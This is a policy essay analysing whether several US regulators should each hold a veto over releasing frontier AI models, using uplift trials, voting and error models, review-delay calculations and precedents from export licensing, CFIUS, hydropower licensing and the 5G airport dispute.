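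A domain regulator could use the same centres, which would be much faster than recruiting its own team. But the centres' staff have relevant experience mostly in AI and cybersecurity, so a bank supervisor would still have to explain how banks fail.

Sharing testers would also help developers. In discussing the EU's cybersecurity plans, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that AI companies could face several inconsistent processes for access and evaluation, which would slow the release of tools that defenders need. Five domain regulators with separate laboratories could create the same problem within one country.

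### What a hacking test leaves out

Even an agency with full access and good staff may not learn what it needs from a test. In their joint statement, published by the FCA, the British authorities said that frontier models' cyber abilities already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve. Two months later, Bailey said that success in a simulated network doesn't by itself show that a model could reliably attack a well-defended bank. He cited evidence that the best models still struggle to work reliably and covertly in realistic conditions, but added that this might not last.

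These statements can both be true, but a regulator that had to rule on Tern could cite the first to justify refusing it and the second to justify approving it.

In the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026), the committee responsible for the stability of Britain's financial system concluded that the danger depends on how fast models improve, how far their abilities spread to criminals, and how quickly firms strengthen their defences. A test of Tern would measure only what the model can do now. The form of release affects how quickly criminals get the model, and bank supervisors know far more than AI testers about the state of banks' defences.

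The committee also found that when models find many more flaws, banks have to change their software faster and more often, which can itself cause errors and outages. Anthropic said that by May 22 Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software alone. A model could therefore disrupt banks even if nobody used it for an attack, a risk that a hacking benchmark would miss. This shows what domain expertise adds, and the committee could contribute it without a veto.

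### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Biology has a better test of real-world harm than most fields, and it shows how hard such evidence is to use. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial run in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. Researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet and AI models, and the other only the internet.

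Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences weren't significant either. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group.

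The researchers also combined the results in an analysis they had not planned before the trial. It suggested that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made people somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely.

The main result is also uncertain, because only nine people finished. A rough calculation from the trial's numbers gives a 95% interval from a fall of nine percentage points to a rise of six, which would nearly double the completion rate. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

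Two competent regulators could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same trial. If the law required the agency to show that a model was dangerous, the agency would probably have to approve it, because the trial found no significant effect. But the trial also did not rule out a large effect, so the agency could refuse if the law instead required the developer to show that its model added little danger, as drug law requires companies to show that their products are safe.

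They could also disagree about whom the trial represents. Tern helps a trained biologist, who already knows how to grow cells and might gain much more or much less from good advice than a novice would. Someone with a serious plan might also spend longer learning to use the model than the participants did.

The trial's timing is also a problem. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, about six months after they finished the trial, and developers had already released newer models by then. The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 are far too few for such a trial. If a regulator required a new trial for every release, it would delay each model by months. If it relied on the last trial instead, it would be judging a new model by evidence about an old one.

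### What developers' thresholds mean

Developers use faster tests, such as written exams, expert attempts to bypass the safeguards, and planning exercises. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, compared with 25% for those using only the internet. Anthropic said it could not rule out that the model needed stronger safeguards, and added them.

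This looks like a much larger effect than Hong and colleagues found, but writing a plan is very different from carrying it out. The two trials also used different people and models, so they don't contradict each other. A regulator might conclude from the written trial alone that the danger was proven, or from the laboratory trial alone that there was little to worry about.

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known types of weapon and a higher one for help with new types. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of new models, agreed but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

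A biosecurity agency could cite the lower threshold as a reason to refuse Opus 5.5, since Anthropic itself treats the model as potentially useful to someone making a weapon. It could instead approve the model because Anthropic has added safeguards and the more serious danger appears to be absent. Anthropic's thresholds determine which safeguards the company applies, so a regulator would still have to decide for itself what risk was acceptable.

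An agency could reduce arguments over test results by announcing its limits before it saw them. For example, it could say that it would refuse to allow an open-weight release if the model more than doubled novices' success in the laboratory, and specify how certain it had to be of that effect. It would still have to choose those numbers with little evidence about how laboratory success translates into deaths.

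### Whether authority would bring money and expertise

Supporters of a veto can reply that agencies lack access, staff and tests because nobody has given them a job that requires these things. The FDA, for example, hired more drug reviewers once companies had to pay fees.

This reply is most convincing on access. The Fed spent months asking for Mythos because it had no legal right to it. If Anthropic had needed the Fed's approval, it would have had a strong reason to hand over the model quickly, and the White House would have found it harder to keep the Fed waiting. But Congress could also solve this by giving the Fed a right to test models without a right to block them.

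A regulator with veto power is less certain to get the staff it needs. The Fed funds itself mainly from the interest it earns, and the OCC charges the banks it supervises, so both could hire testers without waiting for Congress. CISA depends on Congress for its budget, and it lost a third of its staff despite being responsible for critical infrastructure. A biosecurity agency could end up in the same position if the law giving it a veto didn't also give it its own source of funding. Even with a generous budget, an agency would need time to hire, because qualified testers are scarce.

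Veto power could also help regulators get tests funded. A developer has little reason to fund a laboratory trial with 640 people if it can release its model anyway, and a regulator could require several developers to share the cost. But an agency with a veto still wouldn't know how to test whether thousands of copies of Tern would cause a market panic. Until researchers find a method, it would probably either rely on the developer's account or block the release out of caution.

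Congress could therefore give agencies access and money first, and make their decisions binding only after they had published a test and shown they could run it. A cybersecurity test might be ready soon, since a classified benchmark is already in development. A biology test would take longer. An agency might never be ready, because developers would have a good reason to dispute every proposed test. A fixed start date would pressure both sides, but it could give an agency a veto before it knew how to use it.

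## How several vetoes change errors and delay

Suppose Congress gives each of four agencies a veto over Tern. Each extra veto makes it less likely that a dangerous model gets through and more likely that an agency blocks a safe one. The probabilities and review times below are illustrative, because nobody knows how often regulators would misjudge a frontier model.

### When every agency can see the danger

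If n agencies each have a veto, a model needs all n approvals. Suppose each agency independently approves a safe model with probability a and a dangerous one with probability b. The probability that all n approve is then a^n for a safe model and b^n for a dangerous one. The table uses a = 0.9 and b = 0.3.

| Agencies with a veto | Safe models approved | Dangerous models approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% |
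| 2 | 81% | 9% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 0.8% |

Four vetoes almost eliminate missed dangers, but they wrongly refuse 34% of safe models, compared with 10% for a single veto.

Whether a veto is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose 50 out of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a single agency blocks 35 of those and 95 of the 950 safe ones. Its veto is worth having if releasing a dangerous model does more than 95/35, or about 2.7, times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

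A fourth agency changes the outcome only for models that the other three have approved, about 693 safe and 1.4 dangerous. It blocks 69 of the safe models and, on average, slightly less than one of the dangerous ones. Adding it is justified only if releasing a dangerous model does at least about 73 times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analysed this trade-off for organisations that choose between projects. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes up through several levels, and each must approve it. In a polyarchy, one approval from any unit is enough. A committee falls in between and accepts a project if at least k of its n members approve it.

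They prove that a hierarchy should have fewer levels when projects are better on average or when each review costs more. By the same logic, the case for many vetoes over AI models gets weaker if nearly all models are safe. But their result assumes that reviewers are equally skilled, have the same aims, and tell each other only "yes" or "no". Domain regulators differ in skill and aims.

### When only one agency can see it

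The b^n formula assumes that a bank supervisor is as likely as a biosecurity agency to notice that Tern could help someone make a virus. If that were true, there would be little reason to involve domain regulators.

Suppose instead that only the biosecurity agency can recognise this danger. It approves the dangerous model with probability 0.3, while the other three treat it like any safe model and approve it with probability 0.9. The model passes with probability 0.3 × 0.9^3 = 0.219, which is 27 times the 0.008 that the first formula gives. The other three agencies help a little only because each mistakenly refuses a tenth of all models.

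Four specialist vetoes therefore protect much less than four general ones would, but each specialist is much harder to replace. Without the biosecurity agency, the other three would approve 693 of the 950 safe models and 36 of the 50 dangerous ones. Adding its veto would block another 69 safe models and about 26 dangerous ones, so the veto is worthwhile if approving a dangerous model does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as refusing a safe one.

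In general, if q is the probability that a model is dangerous in the specialist's field and otherwise safe, the cost ratio must exceed:

(1 − q)(1 − a) / (q(1 − b))

The other agencies' approval rate cancels out. The required ratio depends heavily on q, the share of models that are dangerous. It must exceed 14 if q is 1% instead of 5%, and 143 if q is 0.1%. An epidemic could easily be that much worse than a delayed product, but a bank's bad trading decisions might not be, especially if the supervisor could control them through rules on use.

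Letting the agencies outvote one another would reduce wrongful refusals, but it would waste the specialist's knowledge.

| Rule for approving a release | Safe model approved | Danger that all four can see approved | Danger that only one can see approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the four approves | 99.99% | 76% | 99.9% |
| At least three approve | 94.8% | 8.4% | 80.2% |
| All four approve | 65.6% | 0.8% | 21.9% |

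The three-out-of-four rule lets through four in five dangerous models when only one agency can see the danger, though it looks like a sensible compromise in other cases. An official with the power to override a veto should therefore consider which agency objected and about what, as well as how many objected. A single objection from the biosecurity agency about a virus may deserve more weight than three approvals.

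Better tests would help more than changing the voting rule. If each agency wrongly refused 2% of safe models instead of 10%, 92% of safe models would get approval from all four agencies, with no loss of protection.

### When agencies make the same mistakes

Agencies can make the same mistake without speaking to each other. Engineers found a similar problem when they had separate teams write versions of the same program to make software more reliable. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that the versions could not be assumed to fail independently. One reason, explained in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software*, is that some inputs are harder than others for every version.

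The same could be true of dangerous models. Suppose half of them are obvious and each agency approves those 10% of the time, while the other half are subtle and each agency approves those 50% of the time. The average approval rate is still 30%, but all four agencies now approve 3.1% of dangerous models, almost four times as many as before. Nearly all of those are subtle.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) extends Sah and Stiglitz's approach to reviewers with correlated errors. In the simplest version of the model, each reviewer's judgement has a part shared by all reviewers and a part of its own, and the correlation measures the size of the shared part. Li and Hai also had 28 language models approve or reject items such as factual claims and computer code. The correlation between openly available models from different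 families averaged about 0.6.

That figure describes AI judges and may be quite wrong for government agencies. If four agencies had a correlation of 0.6, they would approve about 9% of dangerous models that all of them could recognise, instead of 0.8%. They would also approve about 76% of safe models, up from 66%. As the correlation approaches 1, the four agencies behave like a single agency.

Correlation matters even more in larger groups. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. With independent errors, all 14 were wrong about five times in 100 million. A correlation of 0.2 raised this to about five times in 10,000.

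Domain regulators could make correlated errors if they share a testing centre to save scarce staff, or if they rely on the same AI models to interpret the results. Sharing a centre still makes sense if the alternative is four bad ones, but four approvals based on the same flawed test provide little more assurance than one.

Li and Hai also found that choosing how many approvals to require mattered more than modelling the correlation. Setting that number according to how serious each type of error is, instead of using a simple majority, reduced their measure of loss by about 13%. Accounting for correlation reduced it by roughly another three percentage points.

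Political pressure is a more extreme form of correlation. Suppose that in one case out of ten, the White House gets all four agencies to approve a model regardless of the evidence. Dangerous models that every agency can recognise then pass 10.7% of the time, and adding vetoes cannot bring this below 10% if the new agencies also give in.

Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* uses a similar model to explain why the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, had to acquit a defendant if every judge voted to convict. If a ruler might have forced the judges to convict, a unanimous vote is weaker evidence of guilt. If such pressure is likely enough, a conviction with one dissent is stronger evidence than a unanimous one. Likewise, a regulator's occasional refusals would be a reason to take its approvals seriously.

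### When agencies rely on each other

Even honest regulators might not vote according to their own evidence. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote makes a difference only if all the others vote to convict, so a juror who trusts them may assume they have seen good evidence and vote to convict despite private doubts. In this model, the chance of convicting an innocent person can rise as the jury gets bigger.

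An agency with a veto is in the same position, because its refusal makes a difference only if all the others approve. Suppose again that 5% of models are dangerous and every agency can recognise the danger, so the odds are 19 to 1 that a model is safe. A safe model is three times as likely as a dangerous one to get each approval, so three honest approvals raise the odds that it is safe to 513 to 1. A bad result in the fourth agency's own test is seven times as likely for a dangerous model, which lowers the odds to about 73 to 1.

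If the fourth agency thinks a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, it should approve the model even though the model failed its test. But the other three agencies may be reasoning in the same way, which would make their approvals much weaker evidence of safety than the fourth agency assumes.

This temptation is weaker for a specialist. If the other regulators cannot detect a biological danger, the biosecurity agency learns nothing about it from their approvals. After a bad test result, the odds that the model is safe are only 2.7 to 1, and the agency should refuse unless it thinks blocking a safe model is almost as bad as releasing a dangerous one. The agency still needs to know what the others tested, or it may wrongly assume they checked for biological dangers.

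Sah and Stiglitz identify conditions under which a reviewer does better by following the evidence than by doing the opposite of what it suggests. They don't test whether the reviewer would do better still by approving everything.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) shows that honest voting can be stable if jurors can talk to each other or if a divided jury leads to a mistrial, and that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other voting rule. Agencies should therefore share their test results before voting, even though this may make their judgements more alike.

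### How long the reviews take

Suppose each of the four reviews takes 30 days on average and review times follow an exponential distribution, with many reviews finishing quickly and a few taking very long. If all four start together, the first finishes after an average of 30/4 = 7.5 days. The second takes another 30/3 = 10 days, the third another 15, and the last another 30. The developer therefore waits an average of 62.5 days for all four, more than twice as long as for one review.

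The extra 32.5 days come entirely from variation between reviews. If each took exactly 30 days, all four would finish on day 30. The exponential distribution probably exaggerates the delay, since it implies that an agency 30 days into a review still needs another 30 on average. Agencies that wait for the same test results would also tend to finish at similar times.

If the agencies review the model one after another, approval takes an average of 120 days, but later agencies can skip any model that an earlier one has refused. A safe model would need 3.4 reviews on average instead of four, and one that all the agencies can recognise as dangerous would need only 1.4. Sah and Stiglitz likewise find that simultaneous review by a committee is fastest and review by a hierarchy is slowest, though a hierarchy saves work. The extra work of parallel reviews is probably worth it for a model that could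 be out of date within months.

Congress could also set a deadline. Each review has a 63% chance of finishing within 30 days, the same length as the window in Executive Order 14409, but the chance that all four do is only 16%. With 60 days, that chance rises to just 56%. The effect of a deadline therefore depends heavily on how the law treats unfinished reviews.

| Rule | Safe model approved | Danger that only one agency can see approved |
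|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 65.6% | 21.9% |
| 30 days, and silence counts as approval | 77.0% | 45.8% |
| 30 days, and silence counts as refusal | 10.5% | 3.5% |

If an agency's silence counts as approval, the deadline more than doubles the number of specialist dangers that get through. If silence counts as refusal, the agencies block nearly nine in ten safe models without necessarily finding anything wrong with them.

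These figures assume that dangerous models take no longer to review than safe ones and that agencies ignore the deadline. If dangerous models take longer, as seems likely, treating silence as approval is even riskier. Agencies might also rush to meet the deadline, which would get more reviews done but could make them less thorough, as some evidence on drug approvals suggests. A better rule might let an agency extend the deadline once if it publishes a specific reason.

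### When agencies want different things

Some refusals happen because regulators have different aims. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Adding veto players can reduce, but never increase, the number of changes they would all accept. The effect is larger when their aims are further apart.

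Suppose a scale of access to Tern runs from 0 (no release) to 10 (unrestricted weights), and each agency prefers outcomes closer to its own ideal. The biosecurity agency's ideal is 2, the bank supervisor's is 4 and the health regulator's is 5. Starting from no release, the biosecurity agency would accept anything below 4, because 4 is as far from its ideal as 0 is. The bank supervisor would accept anything below 8, and the health regulator anything below 10. All three can therefore agree only on a level below 4.

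The bank supervisor's veto makes no difference here because the supervisor's ideal policy lies between those of the other veto players. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". Counting vetoes can therefore be misleading, since one very cautious agency may restrict releases more than three moderate ones.

The outcome also depends on who writes the proposal. If the developer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can ask for almost 4, the most the biosecurity agency will accept. If the biosecurity agency writes the proposal, it can ask for 2, and the others will agree because they prefer that to no release.

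Tsebelis takes no general position on whether keeping the status quo is good. If the law allowed releases by default and required several agencies to agree before restricting one, more vetoes would protect the developer. His theory covers reviewers with different aims but leaves out mistakes about the evidence, which Sah and Stiglitz analyze for reviewers who share an aim. Domain regulators would have different aims and would also make mistakes.

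Agencies could also make a release unattractive without refusing it. In *Symmetric Tragedies*, Buchanan and Yoon (2000) model an anticommons, a resource that several people can each stop others from using. They imagine a car park where drivers need a green ticket from one seller and a red ticket from another. Each seller raises their own price without considering the customers the other will lose.

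In their model, a single owner sells half as many parking spaces as drivers would use if parking were free. With n separate sellers, the share falls to 1/(n + 1), so four sellers fill a fifth. Together, the four earn 64% of what a single owner would, so drivers and sellers are both worse off.

Buchanan and Yoon apply the idea to permits, including those for a planned resort in Sardinia that needed approval from several regional agencies. For Tern, the cost of each agency's tests and safeguards would correspond to a ticket price. Each demand might be reasonable alone, but together they could make the release too expensive.

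They acknowledge that officials, unlike the sellers, may not be trying to make money and may need a good reason to refuse. The comparison is also limited because nobody in the model gets hurt by parking. The model can therefore show how vetoes waste something valuable, but not whether preventing harm justifies that waste.

### How bargaining changes the result

The car park sellers would do better if they agreed on a joint price. Buchanan and Yoon assume they can't, but agencies often could coordinate. A central authority might collect their demands, remove duplicates and offer the developer a single set of conditions. In the access example, a stricter biology classifier might persuade the biosecurity agency to accept the wider release that the health regulator wants.

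Bargaining can also weaken protection. An agency might give up a justified objection in exchange for help with its budget, or threaten a veto to win a concession unrelated to safety. Buchanan and Yoon warn that a genuine zealot may refuse every offer.

Developers can also keep applying. If a developer could resubmit an unchanged model and get four new, independent judgements each time, a safe model would have a 96% chance of approval within three attempts. But a model with a danger that only one agency could see would have a 52% chance of approval, up from 22% on a single attempt. Agencies would remember their earlier objections, so the actual increase would probably be smaller. A statute could limit it further by requiring the developer to show what it had changed before applying again.

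## What happened where several agencies could block or contest one decision

American agencies have contested each other's decisions for decades, and some publish the results. Departments seldom take disputes over export licences beyond the first committee. Foreign investors usually accept conditions or abandon a deal before the president has to prohibit it. Hydropower owners wait years for licences, only partly because of the binding conditions that other departments impose. The aviation regulator delayed 5G service near airports even though it had no power to block it.

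| Decision | What other agencies can do | Who breaks a deadlock | Main time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Object, then appeal to higher committees | Senior officials, and finally the president | 90 days |
| Foreign investment | Start an investigation and ask for conditions | The president | Usually 90 days, then 15 for the president |
| Hydropower licence | Impose conditions that the licence must contain | The secretary who set the condition, subject to the courts | None for the licence as a whole |
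| 5G in the C-band | Send objections through an agency in the Commerce Department | Nobody with formal authority | None after the comment period |

### Export licences

A company may need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to export a sensitive product with both civilian and military uses. BIS is the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls used against Anthropic in June 2026. Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (Federal Register, 1995), lets the departments of Defense, State and Energy review any application. If the agencies disagree, the case moves up in stages.

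| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First check and referral | Commerce | 9 days |
| Recommendations | Each reviewing department | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, a Commerce civil servant | 14 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority | 5 days to appeal and 11 to decide |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, by majority | 5 days to appeal and 11 to decide |
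| President | The president | 5 days to appeal |

These periods add up to 90 days, the limit for Commerce to resolve an application or refer it to the president. The count pauses for several reasons, including requests for more information and checks on the foreign buyer.

A department that recommends refusal must give reasons and cite the law it relies on. If it misses the 30-day limit, it counts as having no objection under the order. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must sign the first appeal, and the head of the department must sign any later ones. So no reviewing department has a veto, but each can hold up a licence briefly while more senior officials decide.

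Few cases get that far. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2023 Annual Report* counts 37,943 processed applications, of which the Operating Committee reviewed 614 (1.6%). Only 45 went on to the next committee. BIS approved 85% of applications, refused 2% and returned the rest without a decision, and processing took 38 days on average. Its *Annual Report to Congress* gives similar figures for fiscal 2022, when there were 446 disputes among 40,765 applications and 33 of those disputes went higher.

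The other departments can influence decisions even when there are few disputes. GAO's *Export Controls* (1989), an audit for Congress that predates the current procedure, found that Commerce and Defense agreed on 90% of 10,380 licensing actions, but that Defense's recommendations had caused Commerce to change 36% of its initial decisions. Some of the agreement may therefore have come after Commerce changed its position.

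Congress has argued about how the first committee should decide. Its chair normally decides alone after hearing the four departments, so Defense, State and Energy can all oppose a licence and still be overruled. They would have enough votes to win at the next level, but only if one of them appealed. House critics want the first committee to decide by majority, especially on exports to China. They point to a 60% rise in decisions without consensus over fiscal years 2017 to 2019, according to *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach* (2024).

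Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the committee from 2015 to 2021, defends the existing system in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*. Kim writes that the vast majority of the chair's recent decisions followed unanimous recommendations, and that the chair departed from Defense's advice only when the facts or the rules didn't support a refusal. Kim also opposed a failed 2021 proposal in Congress, which Kim believed would have let any one agency dominate. Kim is defending a process Kim used to run, and outsiders cannot check the account because the committee meets in private.

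### Why export licences slowed down

Asking other departments for their views takes time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) referred 86% of export license applications to them in fiscal 2002. Those applications took an average of 44 days, compared with 11 for the rest, according to its *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002*. Some of the difference must reflect the cases themselves, since departments can tell BIS which routine types they don't need to see.

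The recent slowdown seems to have a different cause. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, the average processing time rose to 60 days in 2024 and 62 in 2025, even though BIS handled only about 30,500 applications in 2025. BIS notes that 62 days is still well under the limit and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work. But the average covers only finished applications, and a July 2026 letter from the Senate Banking Committee cites reports that officials were holding routine applications indefinitely.

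In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a 2026 survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, 56% of responding exporters said their license reviews averaged more than 180 days. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, most of them large semiconductor firms, and those with complaints were probably more likely to reply. Several companies said that applications for China seemed stuck at the last step, waiting for BIS's leaders to settle their policy.

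Other evidence also points to Commerce. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that licensing officers were told to suspend all processing soon after the Trump administration took office, and that the pause lasted months. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 30% of companies said BIS kept to its procedures and deadlines to a moderate or great extent, while 47% said so of the other export control agencies.

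The main text of BIS's latest report doesn't give the number of cases that went to committee, so more disputes may have contributed to the delay. Still, Commerce, the deciding department, appears to have caused much of it, which should concern supporters of a central AI authority. A reviewing department that misses its deadline loses its chance to object, but Commerce faces no comparable consequence for missing the 90-day limit, and the order gives applicants no right to enforce that limit in court.

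### Foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. Treasury chairs it. The other permanent voting members are six departments, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and two White House offices. Agriculture joins for deals in its field. The CFIUS annual report describes a process with four main steps.

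1. The companies file a notice. This is usually voluntary, but the committee can also open a case itself.
2. The members have 45 days for a first review. Any member that sees an unresolved threat to national security can trigger an investigation, according to the Treasury Department.
3. The investigation lasts up to 45 more days, or 60 in extraordinary circumstances. The committee can negotiate conditions with the companies, such as limits on who may hold certain jobs.
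4. If the members want to prohibit the deal or cannot agree, they must send it to the president under an order published in the Federal Register (2008). The president has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly.

A member that objects can delay a deal and force the decision to a higher level, but only the president can prohibit it.

*CFIUS at 50* (2026), the law firm Kirkland & Ellis' summary of 2025 results from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, lists 207 notices, 114 of which led to an investigation. The committee cleared 15 with conditions, and presidents prohibited two deals. Companies withdrew ten notices and abandoned the deals, three for commercial reasons and seven because either the committee could not find adequate conditions or the companies refused the ones it proposed.

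The committee therefore has far more power than the two prohibitions suggest. Companies that expect to lose have good reason to withdraw quietly before the president issues a public order. A domain regulator's veto over AI releases might work similarly, with developers dropping features or delaying a launch after a private warning, which a count of formal refusals would miss.

Reviews can also run past the 90-day limit. In 2025 companies withdrew and refiled 51 notices, a quarter of the total, which restarted the clock. They often did this because the committee had found a risk and both sides wanted more time to negotiate. Gaps in government funding also stopped the clock for a combined total of more than 120 days. Excluding those days, the committee cleared 67% of transactions in the first stage, including those filed on a short form with a 30-day assessment.

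Agencies that impose conditions have to monitor them for years. The committee monitored 234 agreements in 2025 but made only 40 site visits, down from 79 the year before. Kirkland & Ellis attribute the fall to the funding gaps. A condition that a person must approve every trade Tern places would have little value if nobody checked compliance.

Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel shows how much can depend on who breaks a deadlock. In December 2024 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States told President Biden that its members could not agree, and he prohibited the purchase in January. President Trump ordered a new review and let the deal proceed in June, after the companies signed an agreement giving the government a special share with power over some company decisions. Both the terms of the deal and the president judging it had changed between the two decisions.

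Zaring, a legal scholar, notes that the committee doesn't disclose its deliberations or explain its decisions. The Nippon Steel case was unusually public, but in most cases outsiders cannot tell whether one cautious department held up all the others.

### Hydropower licences

Private companies and cities that own hydropower dams generally need a licence from FERC. Other departments have something much closer to a veto over these licences. Under section 4(e) of the Federal Power Act, a licence for a project on a federal reservation, such as a national forest or an Indian reservation, must contain the conditions that the responsible cabinet secretary considers necessary to protect the reservation. Under section 18, FERC must require any fishway that the Interior or Commerce secretary prescribes, such as a ladder that lets salmon pass a dam.

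In *Escondido Mutual Water Company v. La Jolla Band of Mission Indians* (1984), a case about a water project in southern California, the Supreme Court held that FERC must include the secretary's conditions in any licence it issues, though it may state its objections. FERC had argued that it could reject a condition if the project as a whole served the public better without it. If someone challenges a condition in court, the court asks whether it is reasonably related to protecting the reservation, supported by substantial evidence and consistent with the Act. The Supreme Court also limited the secretary's power to set conditions to reservations where part of the project stands.

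The secretary decides what the reservation needs, and FERC decides whether to license the project at all. The secretary does not have to weigh the value of the electricity against the damage to the reservation. Before 2005, the law gave dam owners little chance to contest the facts until the licence was final.

Congress changed that in the Energy Policy Act of 2005 but left the secretaries the final say. The steps for an existing dam now go roughly in this order.

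1. The owner tells FERC at least five years before the old licence expires that it wants a new one. It then agrees on studies with the agencies and carries them out.
2. The owner applies at least two years before the licence expires.
3. Once FERC declares the application ready for environmental analysis, the departments have 60 days to propose conditions.
4. The owner or another party can demand a hearing on disputed facts, which may last no more than 90 days. It can also propose a cheaper alternative. The secretary must accept an alternative to a section 4(e) condition if it protects the reservation adequately and costs significantly less or allows better power generation. An alternative fishway must protect fish at least as well as the original.
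5. The secretary issues final conditions, with a statement that gives equal consideration to matters such as energy supply and flood control.
6. FERC decides on the licence. If it thinks a condition conflicts with the law, it can ask its own dispute resolution service for advice, but the secretary doesn't have to follow it.

Government auditors reported in 2010 that parties had used the new rights in 25 of 103 eligible relicensing cases. In most of these disputes, the departments modified or withdrew conditions, and few reached a completed hearing. Being able to challenge the evidence therefore gave owners influence, even though the secretary still made the decision.

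### How much of the hydropower delay comes from the conditions

Researchers at two national laboratories found in 2021 that relicensing a dam took 7.6 years on average, and licensing a new project took five. The relicensing figure is weaker evidence against binding conditions than it seems, because the rules require the process to start at least five years before the old licence expires. Three of those years usually pass before the owner applies.

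Another veto seems to explain more of the worst delays. Under the Clean Water Act, a project also needs the state to certify that its discharges will meet water quality standards. FERC staff told Congress in 2001 that late state certificates were the most common cause of long-delayed cases. States had one year to act, but owners often withdrew and refiled their requests to restart the one-year limit. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that California and Oregon had lost their power to certify dams on the Klamath River after going along with this practice for more than a decade.

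Binding federal conditions can still cause long disputes. The city of Tacoma applied in 1974 to relicense its Cushman dams in Washington State, and FERC issued a licence in 1998. FERC had refused to include the Interior Department's conditions, partly because Interior missed a 60-day deadline. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that FERC could not use its own deadline to take away a power Congress had given Interior. By then the case had lasted 32 years, though arguments about fish, water rights and the Skokomish Tribe's reservation would have made it difficult under any procedure.

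A condition can also end a project. On the Klamath, the Interior and Commerce departments prescribed fishways so expensive that FERC staff expected the dams to lose money. The owner, PacifiCorp, eventually agreed to remove four dams, and crews finished the work in 2024. Lawsuits, tribal campaigns and water quality problems also pushed it towards that choice. Still, a biosecurity agency that could only impose conditions on Tern might be able to stop its release if one of those conditions made it unprofitable.

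The delays hurt dam owners less than they would hurt an AI developer. FERC normally lets an existing dam keep running on annual licences under its old terms until it decides on a new licence, so some owners may benefit from waiting. Tern's developer would have no old licence to operate under, and the wait could take up most of the model's useful life.

### 5G near airports

The FAA, the domain regulator in the C-band dispute, had no binding say over the release of the spectrum. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) controls commercial use of the radio spectrum. Federal agencies normally object through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that has no veto over the FCC either.

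In February 2020 the FCC voted to open frequencies from 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz to 5G. Aircraft use radio altimeters between 4.2 and 4.4 gigahertz to measure their height above the ground, which matters most when pilots land in poor visibility. Aviation groups had warned that 5G signals could disturb some altimeters. The FCC concluded that its power limits and the gap between the two bands should protect well-designed equipment.

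On December 1, 2020, a week before the auction was due to start, the FAA and the Transportation Department wrote to NTIA asking it to get the auction postponed. NTIA didn't pass the letter on, and telephone companies bid about $81 billion for the frequencies. After that, any delay would affect companies that had already paid.

The FAA still had power over aircraft. In November 2021 it warned airlines about possible interference, and AT&T and Verizon postponed their launch from December 5 to January 5. In December the FAA prohibited some kinds of landing wherever 5G signals made altimeters unreliable. The companies agreed to wait another two weeks, and on January 18 they agreed to leave some towers near airports off temporarily. They launched the rest of the service the next day, about six weeks late. Several foreign airlines had already cancelled flights to American cities.

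The FCC is an independent commission, so nobody had formal authority to settle the dispute between the two regulators. White House and transport officials had to negotiate with the companies instead. Some restrictions around airports lasted until July 2023, while airlines fitted filters or new altimeters.

The companies and the FAA made rapid progress once they shared detailed information. On January 16, the FAA estimated that it had cleared 45% of the American commercial fleet to land in low visibility at airports with 5G nearby, and four days later the figure was 78%. The FAA later used information about exact tower locations and power levels to shrink the restricted areas. Much of this work could have happened before the auction.

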